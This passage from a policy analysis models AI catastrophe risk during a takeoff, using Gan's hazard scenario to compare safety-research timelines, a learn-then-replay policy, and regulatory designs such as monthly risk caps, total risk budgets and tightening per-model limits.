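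Whether a regulator can keep both promises depends on how much safety research can achieve in the available time. Without any safety knowledge, the strongest model in Gan's scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which would almost certainly mean catastrophe within weeks. That is 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard almost six times. The minimum time this takes is:

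months needed = ln(h/c) / (a × m)

Here h is the final model's state hazard with no safety knowledge, c is the ceiling, and m is the fastest rate at which safety knowledge could grow if all computing power went into it. The productivity of safety research relative to Gan's central assumption is a, so a is 1 if the assumption is right and 0.5 if research is half as productive. With h/c at 57 and m at 0.236 a month, the result is 17.2 months when a is 1.

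A full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months in the scenario, and the deadline allows 12 more, so there are 30 months to learn. If research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, even 30 months would not be enough, and no policy could keep both promises. In Gan's model, buying twenty times as much computing power for safety research makes that research only 2.7 times as fast.

The 57% calculation assumes that all computing power goes to safety for the whole 30 months, which would leave none for building the stronger models. Gan therefore describes a policy that could work, called learn-then-replay. For the first twelve months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and keeps its first model unchanged. It then follows the development schedule it would have followed at full speed, a year late. The supply of computing power has quadrupled by then, so work that would have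 taken half of the company's supply takes only an eighth. The other seven-eighths can still go to safety research.

Both promises hold under this policy as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that productivity, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If research is as productive as assumed, the risk is 2%. Customers get no service until the takeoff ends in month 30, so over five years they lose 13% of the value of the company's services. The loss is this small only because services are much more valuable after the takeoff. A regulator confident that research is as productive as assumed could choose a version with seven and a half months of learning. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk would be 8%.

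Almost every number here is a judgement. As in Gan's other results, the 75%, the equal split between state and step hazard, and the productivity of safety research are assumptions. The one-year lead comes from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan chose the values for the returns to safety spending and the growth of computing power. The results also depend on whether lessons from the first model still protect the last one. If half of those lessons became useless as models became more capable, learn-then-replay would need research to be more productive than assumed.

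The formula is more reliable than the figures. Any ceiling far below the final model's natural hazard requires a certain amount of safety knowledge, and any deadline limits the time for acquiring it. A regulator who promises both a ceiling and a deadline without evidence of how productive safety research is may be promising something impossible. If research were half as productive as assumed, a company that slowed down whenever it reached the ceiling would need 25 months of delay instead of 12. If research were a quarter as productive, the company would need 52 months.

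Rules that fix how companies use their computing power have the opposite weakness. The AI Futures Project suggests, as a simpler step, that companies might have to reserve 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. Such a rule sets the dates in advance, whatever the research achieves, so the risk is higher if the research falls short.

### Capping the rate or the total

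The ceiling and the deadline together do little to limit the total risk. A plan that met both could still have a hazard of 4.92% a month for 30 months, which adds up to a 77% risk, slightly more than the risk of going at full speed. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until the last few months.

Other plans that comply could be much riskier. At full speed, the hazard in Gan's scenario passes the ceiling in month 13. A company that slowed down just enough to stay at the ceiling from then until month 30 would run a risk of more than 55% in those 17 months alone. A company that spent the first year on safety research and then returned to its usual, much lower safety spending would run a total risk of 9%, if research is as productive as assumed. It would still break the rule, because its hazard would rise about 44% above the ceiling at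 the very end.

A budget of 10% for the total risk, or a cumulative hazard of 0.105, would correctly allow the 9% plan and rule out the other. Gan mentions the idea only briefly, noting that a limit on cumulative hazard would bound the probability directly but would face the same deadline problem.

A third possibility is a limit on each model that tightens as the number of models grows. To compare the designs, suppose a government wants to keep the total risk to 10% over five years, and three companies each release four models a year, making 60 in all. The government could allow each company a risk of about 0.06% a month, or each model about 0.18%. The table shows the total risk if circumstances change and companies use their full allowances. The per-model columns assume that all the risk comes from new models.

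| What changes | Cap on each company's monthly risk | Budget for the total | Fixed limit per model | Limit per model that tightens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Six companies instead of three | 19% | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Ten years instead of five | 19% | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Three times as many models | 10% | 10% | 27% | 10% |
| True risks are twice the estimates | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |

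The last row is the same for every design, because no way of adding up risks can correct bad estimates. In the other rows, the budget and the tightening limit keep the total at 10%, but by making companies stop or become safer.

A per-model limit can tighten over time without a forecast of how many models there will be. Suppose each new model may use at most a tenth of whatever is left of the total. The first could carry a risk of about 1%, the tenth 0.4% and the thirtieth 0.05%, and the sum would never exceed the budget. This is Ord's diminishing risk budget applied to models instead of centuries. It suits step hazard fairly well, and it sets the strictest limits on later models, which will probably be the most capable.

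A limit on new models would also be easy to evade, because companies would argue that a new system was only an update to an old one, which is the splitting problem in reverse. They would also have a reason to save up improvements and release them in a few large jumps, although small upgrades may be safer. The first companies would use most of the allowance, leaving little for a newcomer with a better safety record. The limit would also do nothing to reduce the hazard from models already in use.

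A budget for the total covers both kinds of hazard, but regulators would have to estimate each company's hazard every month, add it to a running total and decide how to divide the budget. They would face the same disputes over shares that the FAA foresaw for satellites. A budget alone would also let a company use its whole allowance in a single month, so it works best with a monthly cap.

For example, the AI Futures Project's 40% is equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. If that were the total budget, three companies each running a 1% risk a month would exhaust it in the seventeenth month. A cap on the rate of risk alone would let them continue. With a budget, everyone would know from the start roughly when it would run out, and a company that cut its hazard early could save the unused part for the dangerous stage at the end, which a cap doesn't allow.

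A risk budget would be hardest to enforce once it was used up. Systems already in use would keep adding to the total even if the training of new models stopped. The government would have to make companies switch off the dangerous ones, even though customers depended on them, rivals abroad were still running theirs, and nothing had yet gone wrong.
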